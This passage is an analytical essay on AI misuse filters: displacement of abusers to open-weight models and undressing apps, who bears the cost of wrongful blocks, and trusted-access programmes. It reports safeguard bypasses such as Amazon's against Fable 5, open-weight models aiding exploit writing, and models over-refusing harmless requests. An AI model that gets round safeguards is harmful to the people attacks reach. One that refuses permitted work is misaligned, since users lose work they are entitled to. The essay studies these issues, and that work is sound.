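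Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, so about one in ten had turned up on Hugging Face. That 10 per cent is a share of models, and it should not be used in the displacement formula as the share of misuse that moved. The share of misuse could be higher, because any number of people can use a single copy and the users who saved the models may have started with the most popular ones. It could also be lower, because the copies were harder to find and casual visitors to Civitai may have given up. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would measure displacement better than counting files.

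The ban also could not eliminate models that people had already downloaded, as Wagner and Cetinic (2025) point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and classed 33,804 as built to copy a real person's likeness. On the Oxford figures, the average celebrity model had about 430 downloads. Deleting a model from Civitai stopped new downloads there, but anyone who had kept a copy could still use it.

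A few people can restore the supply for many others. In the Oxford count, only 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity models, and one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, which would affect far fewer people than a rule for everyone. The bans would work best if several sites imposed them together, since an uploader banned from one can post the same files on another.

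### Undressing apps

The most obvious substitute for what Grok had been doing on X is an undressing app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude and takes no technical skill to use. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), people find these apps through search engines, app stores and advertisements on large social media platforms. Two companies removed dozens of them from their app stores after press coverage.

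*It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six sections of Reddit devoted to sexual AI content and found 3,683 posts that mentioned a commercial undressing app. In one of the smaller sections, such posts made up more than 41 per cent of all posts there. But only 1,543 of the 17,386 users, about 9 per cent, had mentioned such an app. Many of them probably also shared referral codes, so some of the posts are better evidence of marketing than of use.

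Mentions of one popular app on Reddit dwindled after changes to terms of service in October 2025, which suggests that rules can hurt a particular app, or at least its promotion there. The decline doesn't show that fewer people were undressing strangers, because the app's customers could have switched to a competitor and its promoters could have moved to another website.

Researchers could have used Genevieve Oh's counts from January 2026 as a baseline to look for displacement from Grok. If the five other leading sites averaged 79 pictures an hour each, they made 395 an hour between them, against Grok's 6,700. If even a tenth of Grok's pictures had moved to those sites, their output would have almost tripled. Oh counted before X introduced the paywall and the filter, so her counts can't show whether that happened.

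Even if all the misuse had moved to these sites, the harm would probably have fallen. Grok's pictures on X were public, while an undressing app gives the picture to the person who asked for it. That person can still publish it, but has to post it separately and find an audience. The relative harm in the formula could therefore be below 1 for this kind of abuse, though probably not when someone makes the picture to blackmail the victim.

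### How far behind are open-weight models?

For hacking, displacement depends more on model quality than it does for fake pictures. The usual measure is the lag between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

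An average over many tasks is a poor guide to any one kind of misuse, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI gave each of two Chinese models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

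AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations, and nobody defended the simulated networks.

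The institute estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Later results make it harder to say that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's own hacking index, 6 to 7 months behind in October. The two organisations used different tests, so the difference doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

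A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the newest closed models are. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A gap that wide is compatible with a lag of a few months, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

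Price and safeguards would not hold many attackers back. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of the two open-weight models, and The Decoder reports the same for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

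These researchers' tests measure what a displaced attacker could do, not how many attackers have moved. Attackers could also split their work between models. A group could keep using a strict service for translation or ordinary programming and use another model for the rest. The strict provider would then see less misuse and have no reason to ban the account, even though its model was still helping the group.

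### What the lag means for a filter

A filter on a new closed model does the most good while no open-weight model can do the same job. If an equally good open-weight model then appears and half the abusers move to it, the same filter prevents half as much misuse but burdens legitimate users just as much. A provider that never reviews an old filter could therefore be burdening its users for very little benefit.

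For many tasks, an equally good substitute exists from the first day. The four-month average lag applies to tasks that only the best models can do. Anthropic found, for instance, that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already spot the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

The delay can still be valuable where it exists. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. In 4 to 7 months, a software company can find and fix many of the flaws a new model can discover. The delay is much less useful against sexual deepfakes, because the women in the photographs can't do anything in those months that would protect them later.

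Abusers who want to run a model at home may have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best available performance within a year or less. Neither Epoch's index nor AISI's hacking tests measures the lag in biology. AISI says its results shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so those results can't establish how long Anthropic's biology filters delay anyone.

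### What criminologists know about displacement

Police forces and town planners have faced the same question for decades. If a town puts better locks on the houses in one street, burglars may move to the next. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by making it harder or less rewarding to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved.

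Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell among places or targets that the project had not covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. It can happen because offenders don't know exactly where a measure stops, or because the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort.

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount the project prevented. When crime moved, it tended to rise less in the new area than it fell in the original one, so the project was still worthwhile. Later reviews of policing in high-crime areas also found that crime in the surrounding streets was at least as likely to fall as to rise.

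The 26 per cent is the share of observations in which reviewers saw signs of displacement, whether a little crime had moved or nearly all of it. It isn't the share of crime that moved, so it can't go into the displacement formula either. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the studies were too poorly designed to give confident answers, and treats the numbers only as a general guide.

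The comparison with AI holds best for impulsive abusers, such as people who digitally undressed a stranger on X because the button was in front of them. Many of them won't look for another tool if that one is removed. A diffusion of benefits is also possible, since a user whom OpenAI bans may assume that other AI companies are watching just as closely and stop misusing AI even if they aren't.

It holds less well for determined abusers, because they can switch chatbots more easily than burglars can switch neighborhoods. A burglar who goes to another part of town has to learn which homes are empty and how to get away, while an abuser can open another chatbot in seconds and type the same request. Most of the crime studies looked for offenders moving to nearby places. Far fewer looked for offenders changing their methods, which is the closer parallel to changing AI models.

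Civitai's users also shared copies of their models with thousands of strangers, which burglars can't do with an unlocked door. And open-weight models get better every few months, whereas the alternatives to a well-protected house don't. So displacement of AI misuse is probably greater than the crime reviews would suggest, at least among people willing to make some effort. This is a judgement based on these differences, because no comparable set of studies exists for AI services.

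### What would measure it

Researchers would need to count misuse before and after a restriction in at least three places: the restricted service, the services and models that abusers might move to, and a comparison group that the restriction was unlikely to affect. Suppose misuse falls by 1,000 cases a month on the restricted service and rises by 300 on the alternatives, while the comparison group stays the same. About 30 per cent of the drop would then be displacement.

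The comparison group is necessary because demand can change for other reasons. Millions of people learned from the Grok scandal that AI could undress a person in a photograph. If undressing apps gained users in January 2026, some may have come because of the news, not because X had stopped them from using Grok.

Providers would also have to count misuse in the same way. Anthropic reports banned accounts and OpenAI reports disrupted operations, so a fall in one can't be compared with a rise in the other. If providers let them, independent researchers could check, under strict privacy rules, how many people banned from one service later appeared on another. Sites that share open-weight models could publish monthly download counts for the ones abusers favour.

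All of these counts would miss private use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of undressing images on 4chan, could not observe pictures made with commercial undressing services or shared in private groups. The researchers also excluded undressing images from their analysis of which models had made which images, because current detectors are poor at identifying AI-edited pictures. Use of a model on a home computer is even harder to observe.

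Surveys of victims avoid this problem because they count the harm whichever tool caused it. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13 per cent of British teenagers had experienced one. Researchers could ask the same questions every few months to check whether the numbers fell after a large service tightened its rules. They would need big samples, because one company's filter might change the total by only a fraction of a percentage point.

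## Which legitimate users bear the cost?

When a filter blocks legitimate requests, a few groups of users suffer most of the loss. Comparing the harm the filter prevents with the number of legitimate requests it blocks doesn't account for this, because it treats every blocked user as losing about the same amount.

An average score can hide how unevenly a restriction affects users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure in its June 2026 tests of Fable 5, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, the same change moved it from second place to 94th. A company choosing a model for its accounts department could have ignored the filter, but it would have mattered to a chemistry laboratory.

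### Patients gained more than biologists

When Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, it wrote in a post that it expected far fewer fallbacks for people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and more help for doctors and nurses with clinical tasks. But it also wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", so the 85 per cent drop in biology-related fallbacks is little evidence of how researchers fared.

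Suppose, with invented numbers, that 88 of every 100 biology fallbacks came from everyday questions and 12 from professional research. If the retraining removed 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the others, the total would fall by 85 per cent, but researchers would be no better off, and their share of fallbacks would rise from 12 to 80 per cent. Some researchers probably did benefit from the actual retraining, but the total can fall sharply without any improvement for the people who needed the model most.

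A service may also refuse biologists' requests that have nothing to do with biology. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies cancer at the Jackson Laboratory, tried Fable 5 at its launch and found it refused everything he typed. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'—or the word 'hello,'" he complained, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He suspected the cause was his chat history, which included biological topics.

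His explanation is plausible, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations. If he was right, the filter in effect flagged him for his profession. A lawyer who asks one question about a virus can start a new chat and continue working, but a virologist's new chat would still draw on the memory of many conversations about viruses. This is one man's account of the first days after launch, so it doesn't show how many scientists had the same problem.

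### The same block in different products

When Anthropic blocks a user's request, its own apps automatically fall back to a weaker model, but the API doesn't. Unless the developer has set up a fallback, the developer's software receives a refusal instead of an answer, according to Anthropic's help page.

Suppose a small company builds a revision app for biology students on the API. If the company hasn't configured a fallback to a weaker model, a student whose harmless question triggers the filter may see only an error message. She may never have heard of Anthropic, and she can't turn on the fallback herself. If she had typed the same question into Claude, the weaker model would probably have given her a good answer.

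A weaker answer can still be a loss on difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, the test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed itself. When the safeguards sent part or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent, close to the 15.8 per cent that Opus 4.8 scored on its own. The diverted tasks mostly covered different subjects and may have been harder, so the filter may not have caused the whole difference.

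The August retraining changed only the biology filter, so it can't have helped users of every product equally. If 80 of every 100 fallbacks in a chat app concern biology, an 85 per cent cut in those removes 68 of the 100. If only 10 of every 100 fallbacks in a programming tool concern biology, the same cut removes 8 or 9. Programmers are much more exposed to the cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had made stricter five weeks earlier. Those who read in August that Fable 5 now blocked far fewer harmless requests may have noticed little difference in their own work.

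### Security work looks like an attack

Filters are a particular problem for security professionals, who often need to do what an attacker does. Before a company can fix a flaw, for example, someone may have to write a proof of concept, a short program showing that the flaw can be exploited. The bypass Amazon reported in Fable 5 let the model write such programs, but Katie Moussouris of Luta Security wrote that Amazon's prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

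Anthropic says Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but that users "should expect high fallback rates". On its help page for the Opus models, it also invites users to report legitimate security work that keeps falling back, so it evidently expects this to happen.

Investigators have an even harder time after an attack, because the evidence is the attacker's code and messages. In August 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude had refused to read another AI agent's code, under a headline about safety filters hindering analysis of real attacks. An investigator can't rewrite a malicious program the way an ordinary user can rephrase a blocked question, because changing the program would destroy what she is trying to study. A classifier that checks uploaded files will still scan the program however she words her request.

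Much of security experts' public protest in June was about the government's order against Fable 5, not the filter. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported their argument that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 filled the gap. The argument also applies to a filter, but less strongly, because a filter leaves most of the model available.

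### AI researchers as suspected competitors

AI researchers were angrier about Anthropic's abandoned plan for hidden limits on AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called the plan "secret sabotage". Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told the Wall Street Journal that it met with "uniform disdain". Some users complained that Fable 5 wouldn't even analyse the information Anthropic had published about it.

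The visible filter that replaced the hidden one is narrow. It covers tasks such as designing chips for machine learning, building systems that train a model across many computers, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Few people do this work, but they include Anthropic's rivals and academics who don't compete with it.

Commercial interest and safety are hard to separate when a provider restricts competitors, as they were in Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies. Competitors are easy for a provider to burden because it doesn't want to keep them as customers. In Klyman's survey of 30 developers' policies, last updated in April 2024, 16 prohibited customers from using the models to build a competing service. An academic who builds an open alternative to a commercial model could fall under such a rule without selling anything.

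### Research without an exemption

People who test AI models for faults have to provoke the behaviour that providers forbid. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud, a tester has to ask it to. A provider that bans accounts for such requests may ban the people looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) describes how restrictions meant to prevent misuse discourage research. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Klyman, a co-author, summarises the paper's finding that none of seven major developers with use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

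A suspension can disrupt more than one experiment, because a researcher may need the same account for all her other work. Longpre and colleagues write that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, then keep to whatever that person got away with. Some may also study a safer topic, such as misleading text, when disturbing images would be more important to study. Longpre and colleagues base these claims on informal discussions among themselves and with their peers, so the evidence does not show how many projects people abandoned.

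Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's researcher programmes, while outsiders sometimes never heard back. They acknowledge that companies may simply have had too few staff to handle the applications, but a doctoral student at a little-known university is worse off either way.

Researchers' position has improved somewhat since 2024, at least at Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The programme gives this kind of research an official route but isn't a general exemption. It doesn't cover, for example, research on whether the model gives dangerous medical advice.

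Anthropic also runs verification programmes for security and life sciences, but these don't put verified customers on equal terms with everyone else. According to Anthropic's help page, Opus 5.5 isn't available in the security programme, so a verified tester who wants fewer restrictions has to use an older model. The life sciences programme is for organisations, so it probably excludes a retired biologist working alone.

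### Who can negotiate?

Use policies can burden whole professions even when no filter blocks their requests. Klyman found that eight of the 30 developers restricted medical advice. Five, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also restricted legal and financial advice, and their rules applied to organisations in those fields as well as to individual lawyers and advisers. Nine start-ups prohibited political uses such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule. A campaign volunteer could therefore break one company's policy by drafting a leaflet that another company would allow.

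Large customers may be able to avoid these rules through custom contracts. Klyman points out that a developer could negotiate one with a weapons manufacturer that its public policy seems to exclude. Because such contracts are usually private, outsiders can't tell how often this happens. A small clinic or a local campaign lacks the leverage to negotiate one, so it has to accept the published terms.

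Paywalls, document checks and regional bans add to these burdens, sometimes for the same person. A toxicologist who has moved to Georgia on a Russian passport may have trouble verifying her identity, and even if she succeeds, the filter will still block most of her professional questions.

At launch, Anthropic also required every Fable 5 user to let it retain prompts and outputs for 30 days, a condition that mattered most to users with confidential information. Most people probably didn't mind, but some testing companies withheld their private questions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation under that rule. A law firm or a hospital could have the same objection. Retention helps a provider investigate misuse, so these organisations, too, gave something up because of what other users might do.

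### Paying for a refused request

Under the rules in force in autumn 2026, what Anthropic charges for a blocked request depends on when the block happens and which classifier causes it:

- If the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays for the request.
- If the cybersecurity classifier does so, the customer pays nothing.
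- If any classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and for the part of the answer already written.
- If the request then goes to a weaker model, the customer pays separately for that model's answer. Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of having the new model process the earlier conversation again.

The charge for a blocked request is usually small. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that rate, a blocked question of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, and a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of scientific papers would cost a dollar. A biologist who asks short questions would hardly notice the charge. Someone who uses the model to review a large literature could lose a significant amount of money, and would then pay again for the weaker model's answer.

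Charging for blocked requests is meant to deter attackers. They often have to send huge numbers of requests before one gets through, so even a tiny charge adds up. In one of Anthropic's experiments, people attacking a filter sent 695,000 queries. At 1,000 tokens each, that many blocked requests would cost about $7,000. This could deter a hobbyist, but not a government or a company that wants to copy the model.

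Legitimate customers pay the same price per token as attackers. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before an answer only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates. These include biology but not cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity filter presumably makes more mistakes. Programmers may therefore be wrongly blocked more often, but they don't pay when the block comes before an answer.

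A low false positive rate protects customers less than it seems to if Anthropic excludes deliberate blocks from that rate, as it does in its Fable 5.1 documentation. A toxicologist with a legitimate question about a poison could then have to pay for a deliberate refusal that wouldn't count as a false positive.

Developers pay for the API requests their apps send, so the company behind the biology revision app would pay for its students' blocked questions as well as the answered ones. It could absorb the cost, raise its prices or drop the topics that lead to blocked questions. If it dropped them, students would lose those topics completely, and Anthropic would see fewer blocked requests.

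### Why complaints are a poor guide

Providers rely partly on complaints to find errors in their filters. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem mistaken and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. Complaints help identify individual errors, but they give a misleading picture of which legitimate users are harmed.

Many blocked users never complain. Some rephrase the question, as Anthropic recommends, and continue working. Others accept a weaker answer or move to a competitor. The student using the revision app may not know that a filter was involved.

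People who complain aren't typical. Programmers are used to filing bug reports, and many post about AI tools every day. An immunologist at a major laboratory can get his complaint into the Wall Street Journal. Another user attracted attention with a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria", which is funny and easy to understand. A blocked request about the toxicity of an obscure compound is less likely to attract attention, even if the user loses a week's work.

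Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 programmers and 1,000 nurses, and 5 per cent of the programmers complain but only 0.5 per cent of the nurses do. The provider receives 50 complaints from programmers and five from nurses. If it divides its time according to the number of complaints, it will spend ten times as long on the programmers' complaints, although both groups had the same problem. The next version of the filter may then improve for programmers but not for nurses.

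Counts of blocked requests can also mislead. Someone who rephrases a question five times before giving up produces six blocks, while someone who gives up after the first produces one. If many biologists stop using a model, the number of biology fallbacks will drop even though the filter hasn't changed. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology, so some biologists have presumably stopped using it. The 85 per cent figure doesn't have this flaw, because Anthropic got it from its own testing rather than from users' requests.

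### What a provider would have to publish

A single rate for all users can't show who bears the cost. Longpre and colleagues cite an audit in which AI companies met, on average, only 25 per cent of the criteria for openness about how they enforced their policies and evaluated their models. To show how a restriction affects different users, a provider would need to publish at least these figures:

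- The number of requests and users it blocked, with totals for comparison, separated by subject, product and country.
- How unevenly the blocks fell, for example the share that went to the most frequently blocked 1 per cent of users.
- The share of blocked requests that independent reviewers judged harmless, including those it blocked on purpose as a safety margin.
- What blocked users did next, such as rephrasing, accepting a fallback or cancelling within a month.
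- How much money it charged for refused requests that turned out to be harmless.
- How many people and organisations applied for exemptions, how many it turned down, and whether small institutions fared worse than large ones.

The first two should be fairly easy, because a provider already knows which classifier blocked a request and which product sent it. The third would take more work, since reviewers would have to read users' questions, and people can object strongly to that, as AI Dungeon's players did. Reviewers could use a small random sample with names removed, though a detailed question about an unusual disease may still identify who asked it.

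Profession is harder to measure because most users never tell a provider what they do for a living. Guessing from their conversations would add to the monitoring that Klyman warns can lead to breaches of privacy. A better method would be to ask a random sample of blocked users what they were trying to do and whether they managed it some other way. The sample should include people who have closed their accounts, since they may have lost the most and no longer have a reason to complain.

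## What narrower measures could replace a restriction on everyone?

A penetration tester and a criminal may send Claude the same request, but only the tester has a client's permission. A general filter blocks both. With trusted access, the provider checks a user's identity and purpose, then loosens the limits for that user, while everyone else keeps the ordinary filter.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes for security work and for biology. Many security professionals had good reason to want one because the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

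### Anthropic's programme for security work

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Two days |
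| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack code | Organisations only, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, for up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

All three levels cover Opus 5.5, which the programme previously excluded, so verified testers no longer have to use an older model. No level allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

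To get Defense Access, an individual must pass an identity check and describe the work. Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

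Anthropic's rules exclude some honest people, though its page doesn't give the number of refused applicants. A solo freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access, however skilled she is. Anthropic also isn't yet accepting applications from companies that want to build a security chatbot and let customers type their own prompts.

Approval can be quick. A researcher who wrote about the programme for AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, was blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon, but this was one person's experience when the programme had only one level. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the page that it expected to reject some eligible people by mistake.

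Approval reduces wrongful blocks but does not end them. In September, Anthropic (2026) emailed a customer to explain how to report a false positive within the scope of an approval.

### What OpenAI's programme unlocks

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added levels for people who could prove they worked in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that the expansion would include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security programme.

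Daybreak has two levels. Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for approved defenders, and Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company published the results of its own test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

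- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its filters on.
- The same model completed 2.0 per cent with Blue access.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, the newest specialised model, completed 95.0 per cent with Red access.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, its predecessor, completed 57.3 per cent.

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol declined them itself. To help the most specialised users, OpenAI had to train a different model. Blue could still be useful for the work OpenAI intends it for, such as code review and incident response, which the test didn't cover. The test also measured only how often a model complied, and on a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model.

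According to OpenAI's announcement, the company controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal promises about authorised use, and individual users need a hardware security key from 1 September. The announcement gives no approval times. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, governs model capability, not who may use a model. Applicants therefore depend on the terms of the access programme.

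Those terms favour OpenAI. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend business customers' access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". If someone uses a customer's login in breach of the terms, the customer must cover claims from third parties, and the contract's usual limit on the customer's liability doesn't apply. A large bank can bear that risk more easily than a three-person consultancy.

According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for smaller organisations over six months, and community banks, non-profits, local governments and open-source maintainers can register their interest.

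### Access for biologists

Biologists have waited longer for access than security professionals. In late August 2026, Anthropic confirmed in *Expanding support for scientists* that the Fable models would keep blocking professional biology, and announced the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. R&D World reported that, around the launch of Fable 5.1, the programme was open to American organisations by invitation.

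Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program more widely in September. It covers drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing, according to Arab 48. Organisations can now apply, and those accepted can use the Mythos models for internal research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites applications but gives no target time for a decision or figures on refusals.

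That page also gives a rough idea of how much approved users gain. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model and scored 75.3 and 74.6 per cent, respectively, on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Most of the tasks evidently didn't require trusted access, but an average can hide a much larger loss in one field, such as virology.

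OpenAI checks what the research is for as well as who is doing it. *Trusted access for biology research* requires a purpose consistent with the mission of the applicant's institution. A cancer institute that wanted help with tumour genetics would easily qualify, but OpenAI should question a dental school that suddenly wanted help with smallpox. Purpose is a better guide to intent than nationality, but this check doesn't help a scientist who is between jobs. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers", but the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

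### What trusted access leaves open

An approved user may have lied to get access, may later decide to misuse it, or may lose control of the account. Any of these could do more harm than misuse of an ordinary account, because the approved account gives access to a more permissive model.

Better account security can reduce part of this risk. Anthropic now requires participants in its security programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which would have interrupted the three-week attack with a stolen key unless the criminals had also stolen the new key. From 15 December 2026, it won't accept API keys for Defense Access at all. These rules can't stop an employee from abusing access her employer gave her.

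Neither company states on its programme pages how often approved users have misused the models, so there is little public evidence on whether the vetting works. A low figure could also be misleading, since the most capable abusers may be the hardest to detect.

Trusted access also helps only people who apply and qualify. In an invented example, professionals send 60 per cent of the requests a filter wrongly blocks, half of those requests come from professionals who get approval, and approval unblocks 90 per cent of the approved group's requests. Wrongful blocks fall by 27 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9), so almost three-quarters remain. Whatever the real figures, a programme for professionals can't help schoolchildren whose homework requests are blocked by the same filter.

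### Using an account's history

A provider can relax its limits for more people by using what it already knows about their accounts. It might consider an account's age, payment record and any earlier violations, and apply a stricter filter to accounts it has less reason to trust.

The chance that a suspicious request comes from an abuser can depend on the account that sends it. Suppose one in 100 new accounts belongs to an abuser, compared with one in 10,000 established accounts, and abusers are 50 times as likely as other users to send a certain request. The chance that the request comes from an abuser is then about 34 per cent for a new account and about 0.5 per cent for an established one. It would be reasonable to block the request from new accounts and answer it from established ones, although about two in three of the new users blocked would be innocent.

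A provider could base restrictions partly on how trustworthy each account appears. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to reduce wrongful blocks. It doesn't list the signals there or publish results, so users can't tell what would improve their standing.

An account's history can make its user look safer or more dangerous than they are. Criminals who steal a customer's key also get the benefit of that customer's good record. A virologist may build up a bad record just by asking about viruses, and if each block makes the next more likely, she could end up with a stricter filter than a new user. A provider should therefore count confirmed violations against an account, but not every block.

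Lower limits for new accounts are simpler, since the provider only needs to know when the account was opened. They can slow someone who opens an account, does a lot of damage and abandons it. They do little against an operation that spreads its work over thousands of accounts, as Moonshot allegedly did.

A provider can also respond to one user's misuse in stages. Klyman notes that use policies let developers reduce the number of requests a user can make instead of banning them. He also describes Chinese rules from 2023 that require providers to respond to illegal use with measures such as warnings, limits on functions and suspension. A warning does little harm to a user who made an honest mistake, but it also alerts a serious abuser that the provider is watching.

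### Rating a bypass before reacting to it

A provider may also restrict everyone because a researcher has found a way past its safeguards. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic proposed rating the severity of such bypasses in cybersecurity by four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
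- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A bypass with no capability gain gets the lowest overall rating, however easy it is to find or use. This rating system could keep a minor finding from causing a general restriction if companies and governments agree in advance how to respond to each rating. At the lowest rating, the provider might record the bypass and deal with it in the next routine update. A middle rating might justify temporarily blocking that technique, and only the highest would justify suspending the model.

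Such a scale might not have prevented the June suspension, because Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about how much the Amazon bypass let users do. But with its criteria, both sides would have known to test whether the bypass worked on tasks that weaker models couldn't do.

The result would also depend on who did the rating. A provider wants a low score for its own model, and an official who fears blame for an attack may want a high one. Under Anthropic's proposal, the final rating can be higher than the calculated score but never lower. That prevents a provider from lowering a high score afterwards, but not from calculating one that is too low in the first place. An independent laboratory would be a better judge than the provider or an official.

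Anthropic developed the proposal with industry partners and asked for criticism. But Anthropic's post describes the scale as an early draft, so the scale doesn't commit any company or government to a particular response.

### Notice, appeal and an end date

Some improvements require no information about the user. For example, Anthropic notifies Claude users when a conversation switches to a weaker model, and lets them turn automatic switching off. The conversation then pauses instead of switching, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model. Someone halfway through a difficult analysis may prefer to stop rather than mix answers from two models.

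An appeal requires more information, because someone has to look at the blocked request or the user's evidence. Appeals can correct many mistakes, as Anthropic's overturned bans show. Anthropic recommends that rejected applicants to its security programme apply again, ideally with stronger evidence. Reapplying is a weaker safeguard than a review by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision.

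Researchers who test a model's safeguards need protection before they start. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, in which a provider promises not to sue or suspend people who do this in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Abusers could claim to be researchers too, so the promise should depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw promptly and not using it against anyone. A provider can judge conduct without asking for a university affiliation, so the promise could also protect independent researchers.

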